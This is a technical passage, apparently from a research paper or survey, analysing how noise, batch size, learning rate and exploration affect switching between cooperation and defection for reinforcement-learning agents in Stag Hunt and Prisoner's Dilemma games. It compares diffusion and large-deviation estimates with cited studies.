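The exponent reflects how rarely the gap reaches zero. The gap has a Gaussian distribution around its resting point, with variance ασ²/(2B). At zero, a distance G from the resting point, the density is exp[−G²/(2 × variance)] = exp[−BG²/(ασ²)] times its value at the resting point. The expected waiting time is roughly the inverse of this factor.

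Large-deviation theory gives the same exponent by finding the most likely path to zero. For Gaussian noise, the probability of a path is roughly e^(−cost), where the cost is

$$\frac{B}{2\alpha\sigma^2}\int (\text{velocity}-\text{drift})^2\,d\tau$$

The most likely path away from the resting point is the average return path run backwards. At distance *x* from the resting point, the drift is −*x* and this path moves at speed +*x*, so the noise must supply the difference, 2*x*. The integral of (2*x*)² over time equals the integral of 4*x* over distance from 0 to G, which is 2G², and the path's action is BG²/(ασ²).

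*Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations* (2021) works through this problem for a process with a restoring force of 1 and a noise variance of *q* per unit of time. Over a long period, the probability of reaching a level *h* behaves roughly like exp(−*h*²/*q*) for any starting point between 0 and *h*. Setting *h* = G and *q* = ασ²/B gives the exponent above.

Doubling the distance G quadruples the exponent, while doubling B, or halving α or σ², only doubles it.

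### Switching times for the example

For the example payoffs, the exponent is about 1.96 B/α in cooperation and 0.047 B/α in defection, a ratio of 41. The larger distance in cooperation accounts for a factor of 4.7 and the smaller noise for a factor of 8.7. Learners therefore leave defection sooner, more because of the difference in noise than the difference in distance.

The table shows the expected time until the gap reaches zero, calculated from the full integral.

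| B | α | Bε/2 | Leaving defection: rescaled time | Leaving defection: updates | Leaving cooperation: updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 20 | 1.3 billion |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1,370 | 13,700 | about 10¹³⁶ |
| 64 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1,370 | 3,400 | about 10¹³⁵ |
| 64 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 million | 9.1 million | about 10²⁷¹ |
| 64 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 × 10¹² | 4.8 × 10¹³ | about 10⁵⁴³ |
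| 256 | 0.1 | 12.8 | 8 × 10⁵¹ | about 10⁵³ | about 10²¹⁷⁴ |

The second and third rows have the same B/α and so the same rescaled time. The learner with α = 0.4 needs a quarter as many updates, but its batches are four times as large, so both learners need about 220,000 interactions.

The predicted times for leaving cooperation are so long that, in practice, the agents never leave it. With B = 1, the formula gives only 20 updates for leaving defection because the typical fluctuation of the gap is as large as its distance from zero, so defection is not metastable.

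### The long-run ratio of cooperation to defection

If switches are rare, we can treat the learner as a system with two states and one switching rate in each direction. In the long run, it must leave each state equally often. The ratio of the time spent in the two states is therefore the inverse of the ratio of the rates at which the learner leaves them:

$$\frac{\rho_C}{\rho_D} \approx \exp\left[\frac{B}{\alpha}\left(\frac{G_C^2}{\sigma_C^2}-\frac{G_D^2}{\sigma_D^2}\right)\right]$$

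Here ρ_C and ρ_D are the long-run shares of time spent preferring cooperation and defection, respectively. In the example, their ratio is about exp(1.91 B/α), which is about 200 million to one even for B/α = 10.

This ratio includes only the exponential part of each rate. Integrating the stationary density of the two-piece diffusion over positive and negative gaps gives an extra factor of σ_D/σ_C when both exponents are large. In the example this factor is about 3, which is negligible compared with the exponential, but it could determine the outcome in a game where the two exponents are nearly equal.

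A larger batch raises the long-run share of cooperation but makes cooperation slower to appear in runs that start in defection. Suppose runs start in defection with α = 0.1. Waiting times for rare switches are roughly exponentially distributed, so we can use the formula to estimate the share of runs that reach a gap of zero within 10,000 updates. The estimate is 52% for B = 16, about one in 1,800 for B = 32, and practically none for B = 64. The long-run share of cooperation is almost 100% in all three cases, so comparing only the shares at 10,000 updates would wrongly suggest that large batches harm cooperation.

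### Comparison with risk dominance

The long-run ratio favours cooperation when G²/σ² is larger in cooperation than in defection. Neither α nor B affects which outcome this criterion favours, because B/α multiplies both exponents. Risk dominance is a simpler and older criterion. Cooperation is risk-dominant if R + S > T + P, meaning that cooperating earns more on average than defecting against a partner who picks each action half the time.

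Risk dominance turns out to be a comparison of the two distances alone. Adding the formulas for Δ_C and Δ_D gives

$$G_C - G_D = R+S-T-P$$

at every exploration rate, provided that both outcomes are stable. The noise always differs in the same direction:

$$\sigma_D^2-\sigma_C^2 = (1-\varepsilon)\left[(R-S)^2-(T-P)^2\right]$$

In a Stag Hunt, R > T and S < P, so R − S > T − P and defection is always noisier. If cooperation is risk-dominant, it has both the larger distance and the smaller noise, so the criterion must favour it.

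Cooperation does not have to be risk-dominant to last, though. With (R, S, T, P) = (1.9, 0, 1.1, 1), R + S is 1.9 and T + P is 2.1, so defection is risk-dominant. At ε = 0.1, the distance is 0.71 in cooperation and 0.91 in defection. But σ² is 0.19 in cooperation and 3.43 in defection, because defecting earns almost the same whatever the partner does. The exponents are 2.65 B/α for cooperation and 0.24 B/α for defection, so in the long run the learner cooperates almost all the time.

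As exploration becomes very rare, the criterion for a Stag Hunt simplifies to

$$(R-T)(R-S) > (P-S)(T-P)$$

With S = 0, T = 1.1 and P = 1, this holds for any R above about 1.18, whereas risk dominance requires R above 2.1. For any R between these thresholds, a large population of the copying agents that Traulsen and Hauert studied would favour defection. Which outcome survives noise can therefore depend on whether agents copy one another or learn from their own rewards.

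Meylahn and Schäfer's rule for agents with memory also compares distances without dividing by the noise, and it does not depend on α. In their simulations, it predicted whether agents would spend more time on cooperative strategies or on defection with macro F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95. This score averages the classification accuracy for the two outcomes, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. Distances alone can thus predict well in some games, but in the Stag Hunt with R = 1.9 they predict the wrong outcome if the diffusion is accurate.

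The main text of Geng and colleagues gives the switching rates only in the limit of rare exploration, with exponents of B(R − T)²/[α(T − P)²] for leaving cooperation and B(P − S)²/[α(R − S)²] for leaving defection. For the payoffs (4, 0, 2, 1), these are 4 B/α and 0.0625 B/α. At ε = 0.1, the exponent for leaving cooperation is about twice the correct value of 1.96 B/α, because the limit omits the noise from an exploring partner, who sometimes turns a reward of 4 into 0. Even at ε = 0.01, the full formula gives 3.67 B/α. The full formula, in the paper's supplement, is therefore the better choice for a specific exploration rate.

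### When batches are too small for the formula

The formula uses the large-batch variance, which is accurate only if Bε/2 is well above 1. With ε = 0.1, Bε/2 is only 3.2 at B = 64, and about 4% of batches contain no sample of the less favoured action. At B = 16 it is 0.8, and 44% of batches contain none.

We can estimate the resulting error by replacing the large-batch variance with the exact average of 1/*N* from the noise derivation, where *N* is the number of times an action occurs in a batch. The table compares the exponents for leaving defection with α = 0.1 and γ = 0. We still treat the noise as Gaussian.

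| B | Bε/2 | Exponent from the formula | Exponent with the exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| 256 | 12.8 | 121.3 | 111.4 |

The formula overstates the noise at B = 16, and its switching time is 50 to 100 times too short. At B = 64, it understates the noise, and its switching time is roughly a thousand times too long.

Larger batches do not remove the error. The relative error of the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but it multiplies an exponent that grows in proportion to B. The difference between the two exponents approaches a constant, about 9 for these settings, so the formula's switching time remains about 8,000 times too long however large B becomes. This is consistent with Geng and colleagues, who give the formula as an approximation for the logarithm of the time. A 1% error in the logarithm can still mean a large error in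 the time itself.

The finite size of α has a similar effect. The diffusion's variance is too small by a fraction α/2, so its exponent is too large by BG²/(2σ²). In the escape from defection with B = 64, this excess is 1.5 for any α, which makes the predicted time about 4.5 times too long. Two-valued payoffs add a further error because their noise is not Gaussian.

These limits leave little room for testing the formula in this game at ε = 0.1. A batch size of 200 would raise Bε/2 to 10, but α would then have to be about 0.67 for a learner to leave defection within a million updates on average. That is far too large for a diffusion approximation.

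More exploration makes the formula usable over a range of settings. With ε = 0.4, B = 50 and α = 0.1, Bε/2 is 10, so practically every batch contains both actions. The distance from defection to zero falls to 0.4, σ² is 13, and the formula gives an expected time of about 3,700 updates. The corrections for batch size and finite α together lower the exponent by less than 1, so a self-play experiment at these settings could test the formula directly.

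### Two separate learners instead of self-play

Two separate agents also face a difficulty that doesn't arise in self-play, because their two value gaps need not reach zero at the same time. While both agents prefer defection, each gap follows the same equation as in self-play. If the agents' noise is independent, the expected time until the first of them changes its preference is about half the self-play value.

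The agent that now prefers cooperation still faces a defector, so the drift pulls its gap back towards −0.85. Its partner now faces a cooperator, so the partner's gap starts to rise towards 1.85. The pair reaches cooperation only if the partner's gap turns positive before the first agent's gap turns negative again.

The exponent for a complete switch is therefore at least the self-play value, because at least one gap has to reach zero without help from the other agent. It is at most twice that value, because noise can also move both gaps to zero at the same time, and the exponent for this is twice that for moving one gap. For leaving defection with B = 16 and α = 0.1, the exponent is between 7.6 and 15.2, so the expected time could be from thousands to tens of millions of updates.

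The range is narrower if both agents learn from the same rounds. Near mutual cooperation, large shared batches create a correlation of 0.76, so the barrier to moving both gaps to zero together is 2/1.76, or about 1.14, times the barrier to moving one. Self-play is therefore a better model of collapse for agents that share their experience than for agents that sample independently, as Geng and colleagues assume they do when deriving the noise.

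### What the batch-size simulations test

Geng and colleagues also simulated the Stag Hunt with payoffs (4, 0, 2, 1), using α = 0.1, γ = 0.999 and a fixed ε of 0.1. They started the agents with a preference for defection and averaged over 100 independent runs. Transitions to cooperation became more frequent as the batch size decreased, which is the direction the formula predicts.

The simulations do not test the size of the predicted times. The caption describes the trend without listing the batch sizes, but runs with frequent transitions must have used batches too small for the formula to apply. At α = 0.1, the formula gives 13,700 updates for leaving defection with B = 16 and 18 million with B = 32. Batches large enough to satisfy the formula's assumption, with B around 200 or more, should produce no transitions in a feasible run.

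Because the discount factor is high, Q-values take about 1/[α(1 − γ)], or 10,000, updates to approach their final level. The future value cancels from the gap only when a batch contains both actions. If the Q-values start near zero and B = 16, Q(D) changes in almost every update as they rise, but Q(C) changes in only 56% of them and lags behind. The average gap is then about −1.7 at first, twice as far from zero as at rest. Some of the difference between small and large batches may therefore come from this early drift and not from noise.

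A second set of simulations placed 100 agents on random networks where each agent had 2, 4 or 8 neighbours. The payoffs were (8, 0, 2, 1), with α = 0.1, γ = 0 and ε = 0.1. All agents again started in defection, and the results were averages over 100 runs. Geng and colleagues conclude that sparse networks help learners reach cooperation because having fewer neighbours amplifies sampling noise.

Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 4 to 8 also makes it much easier for agents to leave defection. In self-play, the distance to zero falls from 0.85 to 0.65 and σ² rises from 15.25 to 60.85, so the exponent drops from 0.047 B/α to 0.007 B/α. But the formula does not apply to these networks, because a single value gap cannot describe 100 agents whose neighbours have different preferences.

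The paper's other four simulation experiments used B = 64 and lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 during training, so Bε/2 ended at 0.32. They involve repeated games, reputations, changing environments and group games, which the Stag Hunt formula does not cover.

An earlier paper, *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023), found a related benefit of noise in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two ε-greedy learners with a memory of one round. Fluctuations helped these agents learn to cooperate, as did a high weight on future rewards, little exploration and a small learning rate. In the Stag Hunt formula, however, a small α prolongs defection as well as cooperation, so its effect on a finite run depends on where the agents start and how long they train.

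## Where the approximation fails for two simple learners

The Stag Hunt calculation treats the learners' noise as Gaussian and lets α shrink while ε stays fixed. Its long-run shares apply only to runs long enough for the learners to switch many times. Any of these assumptions can lead to a wrong prediction, even for two learners simple enough that the correct answer can be calculated.

### A resting point that learners eventually leave

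In the Bush–Mosteller model, a learning rule from 1955, an agent stores only its probability of cooperating. It becomes more likely to repeat an action if the payoff is above a fixed aspiration level, and less likely if the payoff is below it.

Izquierdo and colleagues study this model in a Prisoner's Dilemma with (T, R, P, S) = (4, 3, 1, 0) and an aspiration level of 2. The size of each adjustment is proportional to α and to the difference between payoff and aspiration. Two agents that start with the same cooperation probability *p* always keep equal probabilities, because each outcome changes both in the same way:

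- If they choose the same action, 1 − *p* shrinks by the factor 1 − α/2. Mutual cooperation pays more than the aspiration level and mutual defection pays less, so both outcomes make cooperation more likely.
- If they choose different actions, *p* shrinks by the factor 1 − α. The cooperator earns 0 and moves away from cooperating, while the defector earns 4 and moves towards defecting.

The average change in *p* per round is therefore

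$$\alpha(1-p)\left(\tfrac12 - p - p^2\right)$$

This is zero at *p* ≈ 0.37 and at *p* = 1. It is negative between these two points, so the mean-field equation takes every pair with *p* below 1 to *p* ≈ 0.37. Yet the actual learners end up in full cooperation with probability 1.

The average is misleading near full cooperation because it combines frequent small steps with rare large ones. At *p* = 0.99, the agents choose the same action in 98% of rounds, and *p* rises slightly. In the other 2%, *p* falls by the fraction α. The falls dominate the average, but each round of cooperation makes the next fall less likely, so there may never be another. For a pair that starts at *p* = 0.9 with α = 0.5, Izquierdo and colleagues give a probability of about 44% that both agents cooperate in every round from then on. The same calculation gives 0.14% for α = 1/16.

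Pairs near 0.37 need a long series of matching choices to reach full cooperation. The probability that a pair at 0.37 starts such a series and never breaks it is about 1.8% for α = 0.5, but about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for α = 1/16. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs from *p* = 0.5 at each learning rate. After 512 rounds with α = 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate, whereas the pairs with α = 1/16 were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

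Izquierdo and colleagues distinguish three regimes, using terms from Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan. In the medium run, slow learners follow the mean-field path from their starting point. In the long run, they stay near the first stable point they reach, which is 0.37 here. In the ultralong run, they reach their final behaviour, which is full cooperation here. Fast learners pass through the first two regimes so quickly that the distinction is not very useful.

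The mean-field equation describes only the first two regimes. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) proved in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* that the equation cannot in general approximate the model's final behaviour. A diffusion approximation does better in one respect, because its noise also vanishes at *p* = 1 and its paths can therefore get stuck there too. However, it gives the wrong waiting time.

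We can detect this failure by calculating the noise at every resting point, including those that are unstable under the drift. Learners can get stuck at any point where both the drift and the noise are zero. We can also start some runs near each resting point. If the outcomes at the end still depend on where the runs started, the runs are too short to measure a long-run share.

### What rare mistakes do to the final state

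Full cooperation is permanent only if agents never make mistakes. If each agent carries out the wrong action with probability 0.001, one of the two does so about once every 500 rounds, and no state is permanent. Izquierdo and colleagues report a proof that the pair then has a single long-run distribution, whatever its starting point.

A single slip from full cooperation lowers *p* to 0.5 if α = 0.5 and to 0.75 if α = 0.25. In the simulations, the faster learners soon returned to cooperation. For the slower learners, *p* usually drifted down to 0.37 and stayed there for a long time before recovering. Slower learning therefore reduced the long-run share of cooperation, even though each slip initially lowered *p* by less.

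The long-run share of time the pair spends near full cooperation depends on how the time between slips compares with the recovery time. Making slips rarer at a fixed α lengthens the cooperative periods but not the recoveries, so the share approaches 100%. Lowering α at a fixed slip rate makes recoveries exponentially longer, so the pair spends almost all its time near 0.37. Knowing only that mistakes are rare and learning is slow is therefore not enough to determine the share.

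The aspiration level also matters. In the version with a level of 0.5, where rare mistakes favoured defection, mutual defection and mutual cooperation both give the agents payoffs above that level. With an aspiration level of 2, only mutual cooperation gives both agents payoffs above it.

### Why rare events depend on more than the variance

A switch between outcomes requires an unusual series of rewards. The probability of such a series depends on the whole reward distribution, but the diffusion approximation keeps only the mean and variance.

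In the Stag Hunt with payoffs (4, 0, 2, 1) and ε = 0.1, a learner that tries cooperating against a defector earns 4 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The probability that at least 10 out of 20 such trials earn 4 is about 10⁻⁸, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives about 10⁻²⁰.

Large-deviation theory replaces the Gaussian estimate with one that uses the full distribution. The probability that the average of *n* independent rewards *r* comes out near an unusual value *a* shrinks roughly as e^(−*nI*(*a*)), where

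$$I(a) = \max_k\left[ka - K(k)\right], \qquad K(k) = \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{kr}\right]$$

The function *K* describes the whole distribution. Its expansion in powers of *k* starts with the mean times *k*, followed by half the variance times *k*². The next term, in *k*³, depends on skewness, or how lopsided the distribution is. A diffusion approximation keeps only the first two terms. This causes little error when *k* is small, as it is when *a* is close to the mean.

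As in the Stag Hunt calculation, the exponent in the expected switching time is the smallest total penalty along any path out of an outcome, but the penalty is now *nI*(*a*) instead of the Gaussian one.

### A case with an exact answer

The diffusion approximation can be tested exactly on birth–death processes, in which a population grows or shrinks by one individual at a time. *Extinction times for birth-death processes* (Doering, Sargsyan and Sander) derives the exact mean time to extinction and compares it with the time given by the Fokker–Planck equation.

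Their main example is a disease in a population of N people. The number of infected people *n* rises at the rate Λ*n*(1 − *n*/N) and falls at the rate *n*. If Λ is above 1, the number settles near N(1 − 1/Λ) and stays there for a long time before random fluctuations end the epidemic. The infected state is metastable, like cooperation among noisy learners.

The exact and approximate exponents are

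$$N\left(\ln\Lambda - 1 + \frac1\Lambda\right) \quad\text{and}\quad N\left[2\left(1-\frac1\Lambda\right) - \frac4\Lambda\ln\frac{\Lambda+1}{2}\right]$$

For N = 1,000, their formulas give:

| Λ | Exact exponent | Fokker–Planck exponent | Approximate time is too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 193.1 | 189.1 | 56 |
| 3 | 431.9 | 409.1 | 7 billion |

Doering and colleagues mention a factor of about 10 million at N = 1,000, without specifying Λ. They show that the approximation is reliable only just above the threshold Λ = 1, where the drift is weak all the way from the infected state to extinction. The two exponents then differ only by terms of third order in the drift. A larger population does not help, because N multiplies the difference between the exponents. An earlier study used only examples close to the threshold, so its numerical results seemed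 to confirm the approximation.

Adjusting the diffusion does not solve the problem either. Doering and colleagues changed its drift and noise to produce the correct exponent and distribution before extinction, but the predicted extinction time was still wrong by a factor outside the exponential. The agents that copy one another in Traulsen and Hauert's model also form a birth–death process, and their diffusion has the same form, so it can misjudge in the same way how long a large population keeps cooperating.

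### Correcting the Stag Hunt exponent

Geng and colleagues use the Gaussian exponent, which for leaving defection is 0.047 B/α with these payoffs. We can redo the calculation with the actual rewards, assuming at first that each batch contains exactly the average number of samples of each action. While the learner prefers defection, cooperating earns 4 or 0 and defecting earns 2 or 1, with the higher reward having probability 0.05 in both cases. These rewards enter through the function

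$$G(k) = 0.05\,\ln\!\left(0.95+0.05e^{80k}\right) + 0.95\,\ln\!\left(0.95e^{-k/0.95}+0.05e^{-2k/0.95}\right)$$

The first term comes from Q(C) and the second from Q(D). The variable *k* measures how strongly the rewards on the escape path are tilted in favour of cooperation. At a value gap *z*, the cheapest path has the tilt for which *G*(*k*) = *kz*. The tilt is zero at the resting point *z* = −0.85 and rises to *k*₀ ≈ 0.0424 at *z* = 0. Adding up the cost along the path gives the exponent

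$$\frac{B}{\alpha}\int_0^{k_0}\frac{-G(k)}{k}\,dk \;\approx\; 0.022\,\frac{B}{\alpha}$$

As a check, keeping only the first two terms in the expansion of *G*, −0.85*k* + 7.625*k*², gives back the Gaussian value of 0.047.

At B = 64 and α = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives an exponent of 30.3 instead of 14.2, so it overestimates the expected time by a factor of about 10 million.

In real batches, the number of exploratory samples also varies. If we include this variation for B = 64, with γ = 0, and ignore the small noise in Q(D), the exponent falls further, to about 8.4. The last two times in the table are rough because we scaled the formula's original time by the change in the exponent.

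| Assumption about the noise | Exponent | Expected updates to leave defection |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, large-batch variance | 30.3 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Actual payoffs, fixed number of samples | 14.2 | about 5 million |
| Actual payoffs, varying number of samples | about 8.4 | of the order of 10,000 |

The last exponent is so low because a few lucky batches can raise Q(C) above Q(D). About 13% of batches with B = 64 contain only one trial of cooperation. If the partner happens to cooperate in that trial, the average reward for cooperating in the batch is 4. Three such batches in a row raise Q(C) from 0.20 to 1.23, above Q(D)'s resting value of 1.05.

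Under the Gaussian formula, almost no runs at these settings should leave defection within 10,000 updates, but the corrected estimate suggests that a considerable share would. An experimenter who saw these runs leave defection might reject the whole model, although only the Gaussian assumption is wrong.

The exponent for leaving cooperation also falls, from 1.96 B/α to about 1.46 B/α with a fixed number of samples. Cooperation is still far more durable than defection in this game, so the correction changes how long each outcome lasts but not which one prevails in the long run. However, the Gaussian path out of cooperation is impossible, because as the gap nears zero the path requires an average reward of almost 4 for defecting, and a defector never earns more than 2.

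This suggests a simple test, which is to compare how far the average reward must move from its normal value along the escape path with the standard deviation of a single reward. On the Gaussian path out of defection, the average reward for cooperating must rise from 0.2 to about 1.9 just before the switch. This rise is nearly two standard deviations, too far for a Gaussian estimate. It is the same for every B and α, so neither larger batches nor slower learning can make the Gaussian exponent correct.

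The Bush–Mosteller pair has the same problem. For the escape from 0.37, we find at each *p* the positive tilt θ that solves

$$\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right]e^{\theta(1-p)/2} + 2p(1-p)\,e^{-\theta p} = 1$$

and integrate θ from 0.37 to 1. The result is an exponent of about 1.81/α. A diffusion with the correct mean and variance gives about 1.01/α. The corresponding exponential factors in the waiting time are:

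| α | Actual updates | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,400 | 56 |
| 1/8 | 2 million | 3,200 |
| 1/16 | 4 × 10¹² | 10 million |

The diffusion approximation predicts too fast an escape from defection in the Bush–Mosteller model and too slow an escape in the Stag Hunt. The direction of the error depends on the skewness of the noise. In the Stag Hunt, rare high rewards for cooperating push the learner out of defection. In the Bush–Mosteller model, the large steps lead back towards defection, so the pair has to escape through many small steps. Simulations at α = 1/8 could distinguish the two predictions, because both waiting times are short enough to observe.

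### Letting exploration vanish before the learning rate

The diffusion formulas apply when α goes to zero at a fixed ε. Research on stochastic stability usually fixes α and lets exploration go to zero instead. Waltman and Kaymak first used this approach for algorithmic collusion in 2007, but only for learners with α = 1, which remember just the latest reward for each action.

Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, extends the analysis to any learning rate α. The learners have no memory of earlier rounds and stop experimenting after exploring their options sufficiently. In this limit, a closed-form relationship between α and the payoffs determines whether they learn to cooperate or defect. The result also covers pairs of agents with different exploration rules. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, summarise the condition for logit (Boltzmann)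 exploration by saying that cooperation is possible only if learning is fast enough.

An example shows how such a threshold for α can arise. Two ε-greedy Q-learners with γ = 0 and B = 1 play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (4, 3, 1, 0), and both prefer defection. Their Q(D) is close to 1. Whenever one of them tries cooperating alone, it earns 0, so Q(C) is close to 0. If both try cooperating in the same round, each earns 3 and Q(C) jumps to 3α. A single joint trial therefore makes both prefer cooperation if α > 1/3, or in general if

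$$\alpha > \frac{P-S}{R-S}$$

This is only the condition for leaving defection after one joint trial, not Dolgopolov's full condition, but it already makes a large difference to the waiting time. With ε = 0.01, a joint trial happens about once in 40,000 rounds, so learners with α just above 1/3 leave defection after about 40,000 rounds on average. Learners with α = 0.3 need two joint trials without too many lone trials in between, which takes about 1.7 million rounds.

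The diffusion approximation has no such threshold, and it becomes less accurate as exploration becomes rarer. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, four joint trials with no lone trials in between are enough for the learners to leave defection. The probability that this series begins in any given round is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so the logarithm of the expected waiting time is at most about 29. The diffusion approximation gives at least 112. As ε goes to zero, its logarithm grows in proportion to 1/ε, because rarer exploration by the partner makes the rewards less variable, while the true logarithm grows only in proportion to ln(1/ε).

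The exploration rule also matters. Under ε-greedy exploration, an agent at mutual cooperation tries defecting with probability ε/2, which is far more likely than two agents at mutual defection both trying cooperation, with probability ε²/4. Under Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature τ, the probability of a trial depends on the gap between the Q-values. At mutual cooperation, an agent with Q(C) = 3 and Q(D) = 1 defects with probability of about e^(−2/τ). At mutual defection, with Q(D) = 1 and Q(C) = 0, each agent tries cooperating with probability of about e^(−1/τ), so the probability that both do so at once is also about e^(−2/τ). Cooperation then no longer has the disadvantage it has under ε-greedy exploration. Fast learning still helps, because slow learners need several joint trials to leave mutual defection.

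*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies a different kind of learner, which tests its beliefs about the other players and explores less when it expects a higher value. For one version of this exploration rule, the stochastically stable states are approximate Nash equilibria in which the worst-off player does as well as possible. Which states are stochastically stable therefore depends on the exploration rule as well as the game.

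Taking the two limits in different orders can lead to opposite conclusions about the same game. The payoffs (4, 3, 1, 0) come from a donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1, with 1 added to every payoff. If α goes to zero first, the mostly cooperative boundary state exists for any ε below about 0.42, and learners that start near it stay there forever.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, avoid the first limit by analysing the actual learning steps as a finite Markov chain, a process that moves at random between finitely many states. Their result, summarised in the subtitle "Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall", holds from any starting values as long as exploration continues. The boundary state is compatible with this result because it can last very long at a small but fixed α without being permanent.

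Comparing α with ε/2 shows which limit is relevant. With B = 1, a Q-value averages over roughly the last 1/α trials of an action, and each trial of cooperation against a defector succeeds with probability ε/2, so the estimate reflects about ε/(2α) successes. Unless this number is well above 1, even ordinary fluctuations are not Gaussian. It is 0.05 in the example with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Experimenters can also vary the two parameters separately. If the logarithm of the switching time grows in proportion to ln(1/ε) at a fixed α, counting exploratory moves is more appropriate than using a diffusion.

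Meylahn and Schäfer, who keep both α and ε constant, point out that the probability of the next switch depends on the exact Q-values, not just on the current pair of strategies. Learners that have just switched may still have nearly equal Q-values and can easily switch back. A model with one constant switching rate in each direction leaves this out, so it is most reliable when the learners have time to settle between switches.

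### Stopping exploration altogether

Many training schedules reduce exploration to zero, in which case the learners may have no common long-run distribution. Chica and colleagues study firms that set prices by Q-learning and remember the previous round's prices. The firms explore for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest Q-value.

The paper shows that the firms keep prices above the competitive level forever if their Q-values meet certain conditions when exploration ends. If all Q-values start at zero, the firms have a positive probability of meeting these conditions. The proof bounds this probability from below using a single path, on which every firm happens to charge the same high price in every round of exploration, so no firm learns that undercutting the others would raise its profit.

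The same argument applies to the competitive price, so two groups with the same settings can lock into different prices just because they explored differently. The share of runs that end with high prices is still a useful measure, but the mean time until collapse isn't, because runs that lock into high prices never collapse. The long-run share of time spent at high prices also differs from run to run.

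### A direct proof for self-play

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves, without using a diffusion or a mean-field equation, that ε-greedy agents that remember one round reach cooperation. The two agents share a single Q-table, and the proof follows its entries update by update.

The agents begin by defecting in every situation, and the previous round was mutual defection. The proof requires starting values that are optimistic, but within limits. In the experiments, γ is 0.6 and the payoffs are those of Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game with *g* = 1.8, which pays 3.6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. For these settings, the main conditions are that the Q-value of cooperating starts between 5 and 6.5 after mutual defection and between 6.5 and 9 after mutual cooperation. Without exploration,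 learning then has three phases:

1. The agents keep defecting, and the Q-value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. When it drops below the Q-value of cooperating, the agents start to cooperate after mutual defection.
2. The agents still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. The Q-value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5. When it drops below the Q-value of cooperating, the agents also cooperate after mutual cooperation.
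3. The agents now play win-stay, lose-shift and cooperate in every round. The Q-value of cooperating rises towards 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9, so they have no reason to change again.

Each phase takes a number of updates proportional to 1/α. If the Q-value of cooperating after mutual defection starts below 5, the first phase never ends and the agents defect forever. So the outcome depends on the starting values and not on a chance fluctuation.

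When the agents explore, the proof bounds the number of exploratory moves during these phases. One update changes a Q-value by at most a constant times α, so a limited number of exploratory moves cannot push the learners off the path. For small enough α and ε, the agents reach a cooperative policy with probability as close to 1 as desired, again within a number of updates proportional to 1/α. The theorem's definition of a cooperative policy includes the alternating behaviour of the second phase, in which the agents cooperate in only half the rounds.

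Bertrand and colleagues also simulated 100 runs of 2,000 updates for each combination of α and ε, with optimistic initial values. Cooperation was more likely when both parameters were smaller. When the agents took their less favoured action 20% of the time, they did not learn to cooperate in any run, because win-stay, lose-shift was no longer stable.

For users who cannot choose good starting values by hand, the paper suggests first training the agents with random actions. With the payoffs above, this gives Q-values of 7.05 for cooperating and 7.25 for defecting in every situation. The value for cooperating exceeds the limit of 6.5 that applies after mutual defection, so the theorem does not apply. The agents still go through the same three phases if they do not explore and α is small, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for cooperation but not necessary.

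The theorem covers how learners reach cooperation but not how long they keep it. Its time horizon grows only as 1/α, whereas the time it takes noise to push learners out of a stable outcome grows exponentially in 1/α. The proof also depends on the shared Q-table, which keeps the agents' preferences identical. Bertrand and colleagues note that in earlier simulations, learners with separate Q-tables alternated between several strategies but played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. Extending the result to these learners would require analyzing their stationary distribution, which Bertrand and colleagues describe as significantly harder.

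## Testing the prediction on repeated training runs

Testing the diffusion approximation requires learners that switch often enough to observe and a numerical prediction that the runs could contradict. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs (R, S, T, P) = (4, 0, 2, 1), the formula predicts that cooperation lasts too long for anyone to observe its collapse. Raising the temptation payoff T makes cooperation collapse soon enough to measure how long it lasts.

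### A slope that the runs could contradict

Take the payoffs (4, 0, 3.5, 1), one learner in self-play, γ = 0, ε = 0.4 and B = 100. The game is still a Stag Hunt, but the value gap under cooperation now rests only G = 0.2 above zero, with σ² = 8.2. A batch contains 20 exploratory defections on average, so the large-batch variance is nearly correct. The full integral for the expected time to reach a gap of zero gives these predictions:

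| α | B/α | Time until collapse, in rescaled time | Time until collapse, in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 121 | 1,200 |
| 0.08 | 1,250 | 356 | 4,400 |
| 0.0625 | 1,600 | 1,690 | 27,000 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 10,400 | 208,000 |

The prediction can be tested by plotting the logarithm of the mean rescaled time (α times the number of updates) against B/α. The points should lie close to a straight line. The slope from the runs should be compared with 0.00446, the value the integral gives over this range, rather than with the limiting slope G²/σ², which is 0.00488.

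The slope is a better test than the times themselves. The diffusion can touch zero between updates, when a real learner's preference cannot change. The standard correction for this implies that real collapse times should be about 2.3 times longer than the table's. The diffusion's variance is also slightly too small, which has the opposite effect, making its times about 28% too long. Both factors depend on B but hardly on α, so if B stays fixed they shift the whole line without changing its slope.

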